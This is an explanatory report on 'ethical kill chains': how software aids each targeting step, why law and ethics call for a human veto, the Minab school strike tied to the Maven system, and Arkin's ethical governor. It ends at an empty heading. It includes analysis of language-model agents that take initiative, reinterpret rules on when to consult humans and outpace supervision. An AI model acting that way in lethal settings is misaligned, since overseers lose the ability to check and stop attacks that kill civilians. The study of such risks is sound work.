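# Ethical kill chains and the human veto over lethal action: design requirements and practical weaknesses

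## What an ethical kill chain is and why it includes a human veto

A kill chain is the sequence of steps by which armed forces find a target, attack it and check the result. The usual version has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. According to a 2023 paper from the Mitchell Institute, an American air-power think tank, quoted by the news site Futurism, these steps help planners put together forces for combat operations. Tiwari (2026) bases a survey of military artificial intelligence (AI), written for an Indian defence think tank, on the same six steps. The process has become much faster. *The AI-enhanced kill chain*, an article from the Canadian peace organisation Project Ploughshares, dates most of that change to the two decades before 2022 and reports that the US Air Force first used AI to help identify targets in a live operation in 2021.

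Software now has some part in every step of the kill chain. An ethical kill chain is designed to keep legal and moral limits in force and to ensure that a person can still stop the attack.

### One truck, six steps

An invented case shows what people and software each do. Its setting draws on *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a fictional interactive story by Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm in war. Airwars writes that advanced militaries already use the technology in the story, including in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran.

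Two neighbouring countries are at war. One army suspects the other of moving rockets through a small town. A flour mill that closed years ago stands at the edge of the town.

The chain begins with *find*. Software compares each day's satellite images with older ones and flags changes, including a truck that has started to come and go at the mill. An analyst reviews the images, picks out the truck for closer attention and dismisses other changes, such as a market that has moved to a different street.

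To *fix* a target is to establish exactly where and what it is. Software matches the images with phone signals and intercepted messages from the same spot, then produces coordinates and a label, such as "probable munitions transport". An analyst checks the label against maps, older reports and any informants the army has in the town.

Next the army sends a drone to *track* the truck. The drone's software follows the truck from frame to frame and finds it again when it comes out from under trees. An operator steers the drone and corrects the software if it starts following a similar truck.

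*Target* is the step at which the army decides whether to attack, with which weapon and on whose authority. The software issues a target nomination, a recommendation to attack the truck, with a confidence score, a suggested weapon and an estimate of the harm to people nearby. A legal adviser may comment. The nomination then goes to the reviewer, the person with the authority and the technical means to stop this attack. The reviewer's job is harder if the truck is moving. *A method for ethical AI in Defence*, an Australian case study from 2022, explains that whoever decides whether to attack a moving vehicle has to consider where the weapon will land and what it will do to the vehicle and the people and buildings around it, and that the answers change as the vehicle moves.

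If the reviewer approves, the army *engages*. A crew releases the weapon and guidance software steers it to the truck. With some weapons, a person can still abort the strike, for instance by diverting the missile into a field if a bus pulls up beside the truck.

Last, the army has to *assess* the result of the strike. Software compares images from before and after and reports a destroyed vehicle. People have to find out the rest, including who died and whether the crates held rockets or flour. If nobody does, the army records the strike as a success even when the target was wrongly nominated.

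By the time the nomination reaches the reviewer, others have determined where to look, whose phone was at the mill and what the crates probably contain. In the Airwars story, an analyst sees an intercepted message in a dialect the analyst cannot read. The duty translator is unavailable, and a machine translation containing the words "launching soon" triggers an emergency procedure. Everyone who handles the case afterwards, including the people who approve the strike, works from that translation.

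### A loose label and a working definition

"Ethical kill chain" is a loose label, not an established term of military doctrine, and writers tend to use other words for similar ideas. In *Warriors and War Algorithms* (2020), a Naval War College paper, US Air Force officer Thorne uses "ethical targeting" to mean using AI to help people tell soldiers from civilians and foresee the damage a strike will do. *Designing Lawful Military AI*, from Perry World House, a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, calls for embedding legality in a system throughout its life. Among existing products, the Australian targeting aid Athena AI comes close to an ethical kill chain. It identifies people and objects that forces may not attack, according to *A method for ethical AI in Defence* (2022).

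These proposals mostly concern limits and better information. The idea also includes the power to refuse, which *AI in war*, an opinion article in Deccan Herald, calls "meaningful veto power". A working definition of an ethical kill chain is therefore a kill chain with built-in legal and ethical limits and a person able to stop lethal action.

"Ethical" describes only the design of the kill chain. An army could run such a chain with great care in a war it had no right to start. Schwarz (2026), in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, thinks the usual question of what would make weapons legally compliant is too narrow, and would rather ask whether present practice is likely to lead to a more violent future. Even an effective veto would not rule out that future.

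### In, on and out of the loop

Discussions of human control usually place the person in, on or out of "the loop", the cycle in which a system selects a target and attacks it. With a person in the loop, the weapon cannot attack until someone acts. The Strategist's *Regulating autonomous weapons*, an article from an Australian policy institute, cites Patriot, an air-defence missile system that can select targets by itself but will not fire until a person presses a "Confirm" button. With a person on the loop, the system attacks unless someone intervenes. Phalanx and C-RAM, guns that shoot down incoming missiles, rockets and shells, work this way once active, and their operators have an "Abort" button.

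When humans are out of the loop, nobody intervenes between launch and impact. This has already happened. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a swarm of ten drones that killed at least two combatants near Bakhmut in eastern Ukraine in 2024, with AI identifying the targets. The Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said of the chosen area, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." People chose the area and launched the drones, but they did not choose whom to kill.

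The three prepositions are rather coarse. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), adapting a scale by the roboticist Noel Sharkey, distinguish five levels:

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests several targets and a person chooses among them.
3. A program selects one target and a person must approve it.
4. A program selects and attacks, under a supervisor who can abort.
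5. A program does all of it without human involvement.

"In the loop" covers the top three levels, though the person's task differs greatly between them. Choosing between four trucks requires comparing some evidence, whereas approving one truck can take a single click.

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action, whereas a decision-support system informs or recommends and a person formally decides. *Target Selection by Machines*, from the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at the US military academy at West Point, draws the line at the selection of targets. It cites the June 2026 draft before the United Nations expert group on these weapons, which covers technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention. In the mill example, software that nominates the truck is decision support. If the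 army instead sent a drone to the town with instructions to strike any truck of that type, the drone would be an autonomous weapon, even if it ran the same recognition software.

Sari (2026) observes that, until recently, forces used autonomous systems mostly in easy cases, against missiles and military aircraft in places with few civilians. Sari expects better sensors and machine learning to widen their range of uses. Decision-support systems also vary widely. *Stop Saying “AI”* (2026) treats software that processes intelligence separately from software that recommends targets because they raise different problems.

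Software meant to support a decision can also end up making part of it, even when a person is still formally in charge. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (Davidovic, 2026) examines agents built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, which can plan and carry out a series of tasks towards a goal. Suppose a commander asks an agent to find out which truck is carrying the rockets. The agent could break this into smaller tasks, redirect a drone, choose which of two conflicting reports to rely on, and return one answer. A person approves the strike, but the agent has carried out the steps that required initiative and interpretation, and Davidovic argues that human judgment in that part of the chain then has little effect. Davidovic concedes that it is unclear how far such uses have gone in practice, but the US Defense Department's AI strategy of January 2026 lists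 agents for work up to and including "kill chain execution".

### The duty to call off an attack

The veto comes partly from international humanitarian law, which governs how wars are fought. Three of its rules matter most here. *Distinction* allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives, never on civilians as such. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive relative to the anticipated military advantage. *Precautions* requires the attacker to take care before and during an attack, including by doing everything feasible to verify the target.

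Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, sets out the precautions. Paragraph 2(b) requires the attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective (the truck's crates hold flour), that it has special protection (the truck belongs to a medical unit), or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive (the truck has parked beside a crowded bus stop). The United States and Israel have not ratified the Protocol, but the International Committee of the Red Cross considers the duty to cancel part of customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty.

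Two features of this rule shape the design of a veto. First, the duty to stop an attack continues after approval, so a reviewer who signs off and then loses sight of the truck cannot fulfil it alone. Second, the duty applies only when the grounds for stopping become apparent. They seldom will if the army shows nobody the live picture, which is one reason the duty to verify has to accompany the duty to stop.

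The rule in paragraph 2(b) does not explicitly require a human to cancel the attack. Software that recognised a bus and diverted the missile would also satisfy it. The international lawyers Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) accept in *Programmed to Obey* that it is hard to find a rule of humanitarian law that explicitly demands human control. They look for support in the general principle of humanity and find more in human rights law. For example, the UN Human Rights Committee took the view in 2019 that states should not develop or use autonomous weapons without first establishing that their use conforms with the right to life. Shany and Shereshevsky acknowledge that states may not accept the argument. Existing law therefore firmly supports an ability to stop an attack, but offers weaker support for the claim that a person must hold that ability.

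Most of the diplomatic effort to close that gap seeks *meaningful human control*, which requires human control over force to be informed, timely and effective, not merely formal. ESIL's *Filling the Empty Box*, an essay for the European Society of International Law, presents it as a limit on machine autonomy in selecting and engaging targets. The phrase has wide support partly because it can be interpreted in many ways. One government can read it as informed approval of every attack and another as the ability to watch and veto. US policy, in Directive 3000.09, uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" instead. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, treat meaningful human control as the right approach to the problem but not a solution in itself.

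### Three reasons for keeping a person

People who want human control usually give one or more of three reasons, each of which requires a different kind of veto.

The most practical reason for a human veto is that people can catch machine errors. For example, a reviewer may notice that the software has mistaken flour for rockets. To catch such errors, the reviewer needs some evidence from outside the software and enough time to examine it. Success is measured by the share of wrong target nominations that reviewers stop, so a reviewer who approves everything contributes nothing. If a second program caught more errors than people do, the need to catch errors would be a reason to install that program.

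Another reason for a human veto is that someone has to answer for the attack. The UN expert group's guiding principles tie accountability to "a responsible chain of human command and control". DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), a chapter from a US Defense Department institute, warns of leaders using machine outputs as "moral insulation", so that a killing feels technically authorised and nobody in particular feels responsible for it. For a veto to serve accountability, it must belong to an identifiable person who knew enough, and was free enough, for blame to be fair. It can serve this purpose even if that person rarely catches an error. But an army can also give a junior officer the veto just to have somebody to blame.

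The remaining reason is the moral view that a decision to kill should lie with a being that can grasp what killing is. *Crimes of Dispassion* compares autonomous weapons with earlier episodes of systematic killing, in which organisers sorted people into categories and spread responsibility thinly. It argues that such systems turn everyone in the chain, from commander to target, into parts of a technical process. On this view, the veto must extend to *lawful* attacks. Shany and Shereshevsky, citing the philosopher Michael Walzer, quote George Orwell's account of declining to shoot an enemy soldier in the Spanish Civil War who was running along a trench holding up his trousers, even though the man was a legitimate target. A screen that offers only "valid target" and "invalid target" has no option for sparing a legitimate target.

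In practice, one of the three can be present without the others. A reviewer with ten minutes, excellent evidence and orders to approve every lawful target may catch plenty of errors but cannot refuse a lawful strike out of mercy. A reviewer who sees only a confidence score and may refuse for any reason can show mercy but will miss the flour.

### If machines comply better

The main objection to a human veto is that people make terrible mistakes too. Thorne recounts two described by Lucas Kunce, a US Marine who served in Iraq and Afghanistan. Kunce's team killed a civilian who seemed to be throwing a grenade but was holding a shoe, and a Marine in his unit shot a young girl in a car that the unit mistook for a bomb. Kunce thinks better software might have prevented such deaths. Thorne agrees with the general point and adds that AI can model a weapon's effects and reveal harm that planners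 would otherwise miss. If a machine came to follow distinction and proportionality more reliably than soldiers do, a human veto might lead to more civilian deaths.

Ramos (2026), by contrast, draws on a human error to argue for human judgment. *We Shot the Wrong People* recalls a twenty-seven-hour firefight in the Afghan mountains in 2009, when Ramos was a member of a platoon of US Army Rangers. Thorne also wants to keep people involved, and recommends pairing an analyst with AI as the most ethical course available at the time. The machine alone should therefore be compared with a person working with the machine. Whether the pair does better depends on whether the person notices the machine's errors.

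Shany and Shereshevsky assume for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons follow the law at least as well as people, and still argue for human choice. Their argument is roughly that the laws of war permit soldiers to attack legitimate targets but never oblige them to. War stays limited partly because people don't always use that permission, and sometimes let an enemy go out of pity or on a whim. A weapon programmed to attack every lawful target would remove this restraint, along with the target's hope of being spared. They tie the possibility of a different outcome to the human dignity of both attacker and target.

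They acknowledge that the argument raises the bar for using autonomous weapons without banning them absolutely, so it can be outweighed if the weapons dramatically reduce suffering. It would also weaken if engineers built weapons that sometimes held back as people do, though the authors see few signs that states plan to build them. They also acknowledge a difficulty in other people's versions of the dignity argument, which is that programmers and commanders are human and make choices too. They answer that only a person present at the targeting decision can change course at the last moment.

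This argument helps the reviewer looking at the truck less than one might hope. Shany and Shereshevsky hold that a soldier who defers to decision-support software has still made a choice, and that the formal ability to override the software preserves agency even under heavy pressure. They set aside as separate questions whether the software is accurate and whether people can verify its output. Their argument is therefore a good one for having a veto, but even quite a poor veto would satisfy it. The case for a veto that works has to rest on catching errors, on responsibility, and on a more demanding idea of choice than theirs.

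### What a veto needs in order to count

Together, the three reasons imply at least five conditions for a meaningful veto. An article in Small Wars Journal, an online military publication, proposes tests that correspond to three of them: whether the operator can explain the recommendation, whether there is time for a real legal assessment, and whether a human makes the final decision. The other two are that the human is able and willing to stop the weapon. Meeting all five does not guarantee a good decision, but if any one is missing, the veto can become meaningless.

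The reviewer must have enough information to see why the software nominated the truck and what counts against the nomination. The Small Wars Journal article argues that an operator who cannot give the "why" cannot validate the target.

In the Airwars story, an analyst has three minutes to review social media posts, phone contacts and location records, and confirms the match without checking the rest of the evidence. The Cove, an Australian Army professional journal, considers a cycle of under 90 seconds and reports that published Australian doctrine does not yet set a standard for commanders who act on AI-written recommendations at that speed.

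The reviewer must have the authority to make a refusal final. If a captain rejects a strike on a truck and the system sends the same target to other reviewers until one approves it, the captain's refusal is only advisory.

A human veto works only if the refusal reaches the weapon in time to stop the attack. An operator cannot call off a drone that has lost its radio link, or a missile that nobody can divert after launch.

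The reviewer must be willing to use the veto, which depends largely on the people around them. If reviewers are reprimanded when a truck gets away but face no inquiry when one is wrongly destroyed, most will learn to approve strikes, and the log will still record a human decision each time.

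## How software finds and nominates targets before a person is asked

By the time a nomination reaches the reviewer, earlier mistakes have become part of the evidence, and some are far easier to spot than others.

### From old records to a nomination

The pipeline starts with stored data as well as live sensors. Armies keep databases of sites, compiled over many years, with coordinates and a category for each. Suppose the flour mill was a fuel depot ten years ago, when an analyst listed it as one, and nobody has looked at the entry since. New images of trucks at the mill resemble traffic at a depot. If the screen shows only the word "depot", the reviewer has no reason to doubt it. With the date on which somebody last observed the site, the reviewer could catch the stale entry.

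Detection software then searches incoming images for objects or changes. Its designers choose how readily it raises an alert. With a low threshold, harvest traffic will trigger alerts, while a higher one will cause the software to miss things. Airwars warns that such programs can have difficulty distinguishing a threat from ordinary changes in the surroundings. A reviewer who opens the image can recognise a false alarm, but will find it much harder to notice what the software missed, because nothing on the screen marks it.

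A correct detection can also lead to a wrong attack. Bureau of AI's *Project Maven AI detection preceded a 2019 U.S. strike in Syria*, an entry in a register of AI incidents, summarises a case that journalists reported in 2026. During the American raid on the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, computer vision correctly detected a vehicle, but the detection did not show who was inside. A ground commander then called in an attack. The vehicle was carrying a farm labourer and two friends; the friends died and the labourer lost his right arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

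Fusion combines data from several sources into one track, a continuous record of one object. In Davidovic's example, a radar clocks a vehicle at 45 miles an hour while a camera tracker reports 38, and the program has to decide whether the readings come from one vehicle or two. If it wrongly merges a truck that left a rocket store with a similar truck that delivered flour, the flour truck is recorded as having left the rocket store. The reviewer sees an unbroken line on a map and could find the mistake only if the display marked the gap where the drone lost sight of the truck.

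Fusion can also count the same evidence twice. In an invented example, the army starts with odds of one to four that the truck carries rockets, and an intelligence report is six times as likely to appear if the truck carries them as if it doesn't. One report raises the odds to six to four, a probability of 60 per cent. A second, independent report raises them to 36 to four, or 90 per cent. If the second report merely repeats the first, the probability is still 60 per cent, but software that treats the two as independent will calculate 90. A reviewer who sees two reports in agreement cannot tell whether they are independent without knowing where each came from.

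In classification, the software labels the track based on the examples engineers used to train it. Air Force Times recounts that an Air Force targeting program was right about 25 per cent of the time in real conditions while rating its confidence at 90 per cent. Major General Daniel Simpson said it had been trained on the wrong data. A reviewer can sometimes correct a vehicle's label by looking at the image, since a bus rarely resembles a tank. Labels for people are harder to check. In the Airwars story, software scores residents from one to ten on how likely they are to belong to the enemy army and classes everyone who scores seven or above as a member, but a reviewer cannot confirm membership from a photograph.

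Next the software ranks the candidates. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, O'Connor (2026) quotes Steven Feldstein, a former US State Department official, as saying that militaries use these systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. A ranking designed for that purpose favors targets that are valuable and easy to attack. Unless the designers also lower a target's score when the evidence is weak, a doubtful target can reach the top of the list. The reviewer sees the order but usually not the weights behind it, and may assume that a highly ranked target has already passed some check.

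Last, the software condenses everything into a nomination, which leaves out some detail. If it shortens "probable munitions transport" to "munitions transport", or omits an informant's report of seeing flour, the reviewer can learn this only by opening the underlying file.

### Maven Smart System

The US military's main platform for this work is the Maven Smart System. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, traces it to Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017. Google left the project in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir became the main industry partner. In 2024, the version at US Central Command (CENTCOM), which oversees US forces in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources.

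Computer-vision models find possible targets in satellite or drone video and mark each with a yellow box on the user's screen. A user can select one, compare the available aircraft or missiles by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack and watch the result. Staff previously moved detections by hand between eight or nine systems. Large language models let users question the system in plain language and look for patterns across thousands of detections. The system used Anthropic's Claude for this in the Iran war. The Pentagon then told its suppliers to remove Claude, after Anthropic refused to drop contract terms restricting its use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. Anthropic challenged the decision in court.

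In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army corps using Maven with about 20 people in its targeting cell matched the performance of an Iraq war cell of more than 2,000. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets, which CSIS calls ten times what was possible before. O'Connor puts the total after a month at 13,000. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that senior officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. On 9 March, the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered that Maven become a program of record, which gives it a lasting place in the budget.

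A thousand targets in a day is an average of one every 86 seconds. That average does not show how long anyone spent on a given target, because many people worked in parallel and the military had prepared target lists in advance. The figures also do not measure accuracy. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up decisions without loss of rigour, but gives no error rate to support this.

Targeting software could plausibly make war safer for civilians. Drew Cukor, the founding director of Project Maven, says that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. Software that gathers the data leaves more time for checking targets, unless commanders use all of that time to pursue more of them. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined the introduction of military AI in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced harm to civilians. Strikes and civilian deaths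 rose after Maven arrived. Changes in American policy also contributed to the rise, as Bureau of AI notes, so the figures cannot show that Maven caused it, but they are evidence against the claim that such software automatically makes war safer for civilians.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the Iran war, a Tomahawk cruise missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. UN and Iranian officials reported at least 168 dead, more than 100 of them under 12 (Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*). Other counts differ somewhat. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps and had once been inside its perimeter. Satellite images show that a wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016.

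The most formal public finding comes from the United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran, which concluded in September 2026 that there were reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The mission said the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target and had acted recklessly. "Reasonable grounds to believe" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply.

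The United States has not accepted responsibility. In March the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a command investigation, which Reuters (2026) says can lead to disciplinary action. In May the head of CENTCOM said it was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). Cohen's July report for CNN, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, says CENTCOM had held the investigator's findings since April. An unnamed official attributed the delay to failures that went back years and needed more study. In September a Pentagon spokesperson said only that the incident remained under investigation. What is known of the military's internal failures comes largely from unnamed officials, and the accounts below are allegations where they rely on those officials.

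They agree that the first failure was in the target data. People briefed on the preliminary inquiry told The New York Times (2026) that the Defense Intelligence Agency had passed the building to CENTCOM with a code marking it as a military target. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report, adds that an analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019 and written a note, but it never reached commanders because the analyst's tool had no link to the official target database. That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, and its replacement is years late.

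The Decoder also reports that the military used seven-year-old imagery. If that is right, the age of the pictures cannot be the whole explanation, because a 2018 satellite image already showed a football pitch, playground markings and brightly painted walls. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody looked at the pictures again and changed the label. In a letter to Hegseth in July, Senator Kaine (2026) complained that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target".

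The second alleged failure came shortly before the war. Cohen's sources say that senior commanders, for "expediency", bypassed warnings that intelligence on possible targets was badly out of date. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) notes that the alerts were part of the platform on which staff develop targets. American doctrine also includes an optional step, target vetting, in which analysts check the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. It is unclear whether anyone ordered it for Minab.

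AI's role is the most disputed. In March, officials quoted in The New York Times' *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* thought new technology was an unlikely cause and that human error was probably to blame. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported the same view from its own sources. Reporting in September had a different emphasis. Torpey's (2026) *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* summarises a Bloomberg investigation in which officials involved in the unreleased review said that some CENTCOM staff had relied too heavily on Maven. Staff entered the site into Maven with other candidates, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. Some users expected Maven to flag outdated records or contradictions, though it isn't clear why.

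Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, however, it added features that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. Such a check was evidently possible to build, but the military did not have one when it went to war. A person familiar with the work says the new features have already caught some anomalies.

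The March and September accounts are compatible. People created the wrong label years before Maven ranked the site, and no public evidence suggests that computer vision mistook the school for a barracks. Maven then ranked the mislabeled site near the top of a list, and some staff took the high rank as a sign that the record was sound. The earliest failure was in the database, and the most avoidable was the decision to go ahead without re-checking old entries. A reviewer who saw a military code, an old picture and a high priority would have had little reason to refuse. Evidence against the target was easy to find elsewhere, since the school had its own website and appeared on Google Maps.

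Most of the staff whose job was to look for such evidence were gone. Torpey reports that CENTCOM's team for limiting civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and that no one from any such team in the Pentagon reviewed the site before the launch.

### When an agent takes over the choices

At Minab, people still decided which warnings to heed and which records to trust. Davidovic's April 2026 paper is about language-model agents that would make those choices too. Davidovic attributes this shift from people to software to four features that also make the agents useful for combining intelligence and managing a battle.

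*Initiative* means that the agent can redirect a sensor, try another kind of analysis or carry on without asking anyone. For example, it might recall that shade from trees altered a vehicle's colour last time, and proceed at a lower level of confidence. Older software consults a person at points its designers fixed in advance. Even where engineers write a rule about when an agent must consult a human, a language model may interpret that rule.

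*Interpretation* lets an agent work with material that isn't in a standard format. For example, a drone may show four vehicles while a patrol reports "a small convoy" and an intercepted message about fuel implies a different number. The agent can treat the mismatch as a clue, whereas older software might average it out. But the user may not be able to tell how the agent reached its interpretation, which makes it harder to justify a decision or assign blame for one.

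*Goal-directed behaviour* is the ability to turn an instruction into smaller goals and reorder them as events change. An order to keep control of the air over a sector might become a list of areas to watch, threats to identify and aircraft to intercept. At each stage, the agent's version of the order can move away from what the commander wanted.

The fourth feature is *dynamic memory*. An agent might rate an area as low-threat, then raise the rating six hours later because a new radar pattern resembles one that came before an ambush. Two situations that look identical to an observer can therefore produce different recommendations, and the observer cannot easily tell whether the agent had more information or made a mistake.

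Davidovic's main example is Lattice, a battle-management platform from the American defence company Anduril that combines data from many sensors and can recommend actions. It shows the sort of work that language-model agents might take over, though she says there is no public evidence that Lattice runs on one. Maven is a little closer to using such agents, since Palantir's documents describe "interactive assistants" for its users, but an assistant that answers questions need not have the freedom that worries Davidovic.

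Davidovic considers three objections. One is that people exercise judgment when they design and test the agent. She accepts that a human need not decide at every step, but thinks that an agent which keeps revising its goals and memory ends up too far from its designers' intentions for those intentions to explain a strike. Another is that people could supervise the agent as it works. She takes this objection more seriously, but replies that the agent makes too many choices too quickly for anyone to follow, so the supervisor would need a second AI system that also interprets what it sees. She leaves open whether that would be good enough.

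The last objection is that a person still approves the strike. Davidovic compares this person to a prosecutor who signs charges after a police officer reports that the suspect was near the scene and owned the right type of gun, but leaves out a video that proves an alibi. To explain why an innocent person faced trial, one would look first at what the officer left out.

Davidovic concludes from this that agents cannot justifiably combine data or manage battles in lethal settings under current and foreseeable conditions. Her argument assumes that human judgment must be part of the explanation of why a target was struck, and that the selection of evidence accounts for most of that explanation. The second assumption is hard to deny after Minab. The first is more doubtful as a test of safety, because her minimum standard does more to protect accountability than to catch errors. Human decisions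 explain the Minab strike well, so a kill chain can meet that standard and still destroy a school.

Davidovic's prosecutor comparison is also slightly weaker than her argument needs, because the officer withheld the video. A prosecutor with the whole file and time to read it would be in a much better position, and so would a reviewer who could open everything the agent had set aside. That seems manageable for one truck and thirty documents, but Davidovic is probably right that nobody could keep up with an agent that sifts hundreds of live feeds. The paper has no experiment comparing reviewers who work with an agent to reviewers who work with older software, so the point at which review becomes unmanageable is unknown.

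Davidovic's conclusion applies most strongly to an agent that chooses its own evidence while one person approves the result. It applies less to an agent with a narrow job, such as searching for signs that an old target entry is wrong, if a person can check its output item by item. She considers a ban unrealistic and instead recommends relying less on human judgment where it cannot be effective, testing people and agents together, and keeping some rules in parts of the system that no language model interprets.

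### What the pipeline has to preserve

The errors above suggest four requirements for the data behind a nomination.

The first is a source and a date for every item. The date should be when the observation was made. In a database like the one behind the Minab strike, a clerk can renew an entry every year without looking at the site, so a "last reviewed" date would make old information look recent. The entry must also record where the source got its information, so that a reviewer can see when two reports repeat a single informant. Without that record, the two reports are counted as independent evidence, and the truck's rating rises from 60 to 90 per cent again.

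Target nominations also have to show where sources disagree. The analyst's 2019 note contradicted the military label, and a link between the two systems could have shown both to whoever approved the target list. Software that combines conflicting reports into one score hides the disagreement, which is what a reviewer most needs to know about. If one source lists the mill as a depot and another lists it as a bakery supplier, the nomination should include both descriptions.

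Engineers should also make the system keep the alternatives it discards, including the second-best label, the other truck that might have matched the track, and the documents an agent opened but left out. Few reviewers will have time to read all of this during an operation, but keeping it lets them ask "what else could this be?" and get an answer, and investigators can examine it afterwards.

The last requirement is to recheck old entries before they can become nominations. The acceptable age of an entry depends on the target, since a truck's position is out of date within minutes but an entry for a bridge may stay accurate for decades. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that software could help by comparing target lists with services such as Google Maps and sending anomalies to a person. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, argues more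 broadly that the technology that speeds up targeting should also improve oversight.

In the Minab case, commanders reportedly bypassed existing alerts about old intelligence, so the check should block any nomination based on a stale entry until somebody verifies the entry or puts their name to an exception. Some staff also took the absence of a warning from Maven as reassurance, so the screen has to distinguish "checked, no conflict found" from "not checked".

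If re-checking each entry took half an hour, a list of 1,000 would take 500 hours, or about 63 eight-hour shifts. That much staff time would be hard to find during a battle. But the targets for the first day in Iran came from lists drawn up beforehand, when an analyst could have spent half an hour re-checking a school.

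## Automated checks on legal and ethical limits

An attack may break a rule even if every fact in the target nomination is right. For example, a truck may be carrying rockets but be parked next to a clinic. For almost twenty years, engineers have tried to write software that checks proposed attacks against the laws of war and blocks those that would violate them.

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, produced the first detailed design with a grant from the US Army Research Office. He named it an ethical governor, after the device that stops a steam engine from running too fast. In *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009), he told the Army that he had finished building and testing it. *Ethical Robots*, a news article in Communications of the ACM, reported that Arkin did not know whether the Defense Department would ever use it. The design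 is no longer current, but later designs share much of its structure, and Arkin explained each step clearly enough to show where it can fail.

### How the governor works

The governor sits between the part of a robot that proposes actions and the part that fires the weapon. It does not look for targets itself.

Before a mission, people write each limit as a constraint, a logical statement that software can evaluate as true or false. One of Arkin's examples forbids the robot from attacking an identified target close to a cultural landmark. Each constraint includes a plain description so that the operator can learn which rule blocked an attack. Constraints from the laws of war apply to every mission, and changing them takes two people. Those from the rules of engagement, the orders that tell a force when it may fire, vary from mission to mission.

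During the mission, the robot's sensors label what they detect and give each label a certainty level. The governor turns the labels into statements such as "the target is inside the permitted area". If certainty about the target is below a preset threshold, the robot is not allowed to attack, but it can try to get a better look.

The governor then checks the prohibitions and blocks the attack if any of them applies. If none does, it checks for an obligation, which is an order that requires force against this kind of target, such as "enemy convoys must be engaged". Without an obligation, the robot does not fire, even though nothing forbids the attack. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan add this requirement in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* because it helps to establish who is responsible for the use of force. But a robot with an order and no prohibition will fire every time, so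 only the operator can show the mercy that Shany and Shereshevsky want to preserve.

The governor estimates collateral damage last. It starts with the most effective weapon and searches for the release position that would cause the least collateral damage without breaching a prohibition. If the damage is still too great, it tries a less effective weapon. A table sets the limit according to the target's military importance, rated from one to five. It allows no collateral damage for a one, low damage for a two, medium for a three or four, and high for a five. If no option stays within the limit, the governor blocks the attack.

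In simple notation, the rule is:

Permit = (p ≥ t) AND NOT (F1 OR F2 OR …) AND (O1 OR O2 OR …) AND (C ≤ L)

Here p is the certainty about the target and t is the threshold. Each F is a prohibition and each O is an obligation. C is the collateral damage expected from the chosen weapon and release position, and L is the most the table allows.

### Two simulated attacks

Arkin's group tried the governor on a simulated drone, which they programmed to propose an attack on every enemy it identified.

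In one scenario, the drone finds enemy soldiers gathered at a funeral. The scenario resembles a 2006 case in which the US military declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral. The drone has identified the target with enough certainty, and the soldiers are inside the area where it may attack. But the cemetery counts as a cultural landmark, so one of the F terms is true. The governor suppresses the attack and reports which rule it applied.

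In the other scenario, the drone finds an enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a taxi to the south. No prohibition applies to the convoy itself, and the rules of engagement require an attack on it. The convoy's importance rating is two, so L is "low". The governor rejects release positions from which a 500-pound bomb would damage either building. It then finds a position that spares both buildings but may kill the people in the taxi. It classes this as low collateral damage and permits the attack.

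The rules would have forbidden the same attack if the importance rating had been one. Whoever enters that number therefore decides well in advance whether a taxi's passengers may be killed. Arkin's group made up the values in the table and the blast radii of the weapons for the demonstration. They also assumed that a robot's sensors would one day identify targets accurately enough. The simulation tested whether the software applied its rules as written, but not whether a real drone could recognise a hospital or tell that a taxi had people in it.

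### Stopping the machine and overruling it

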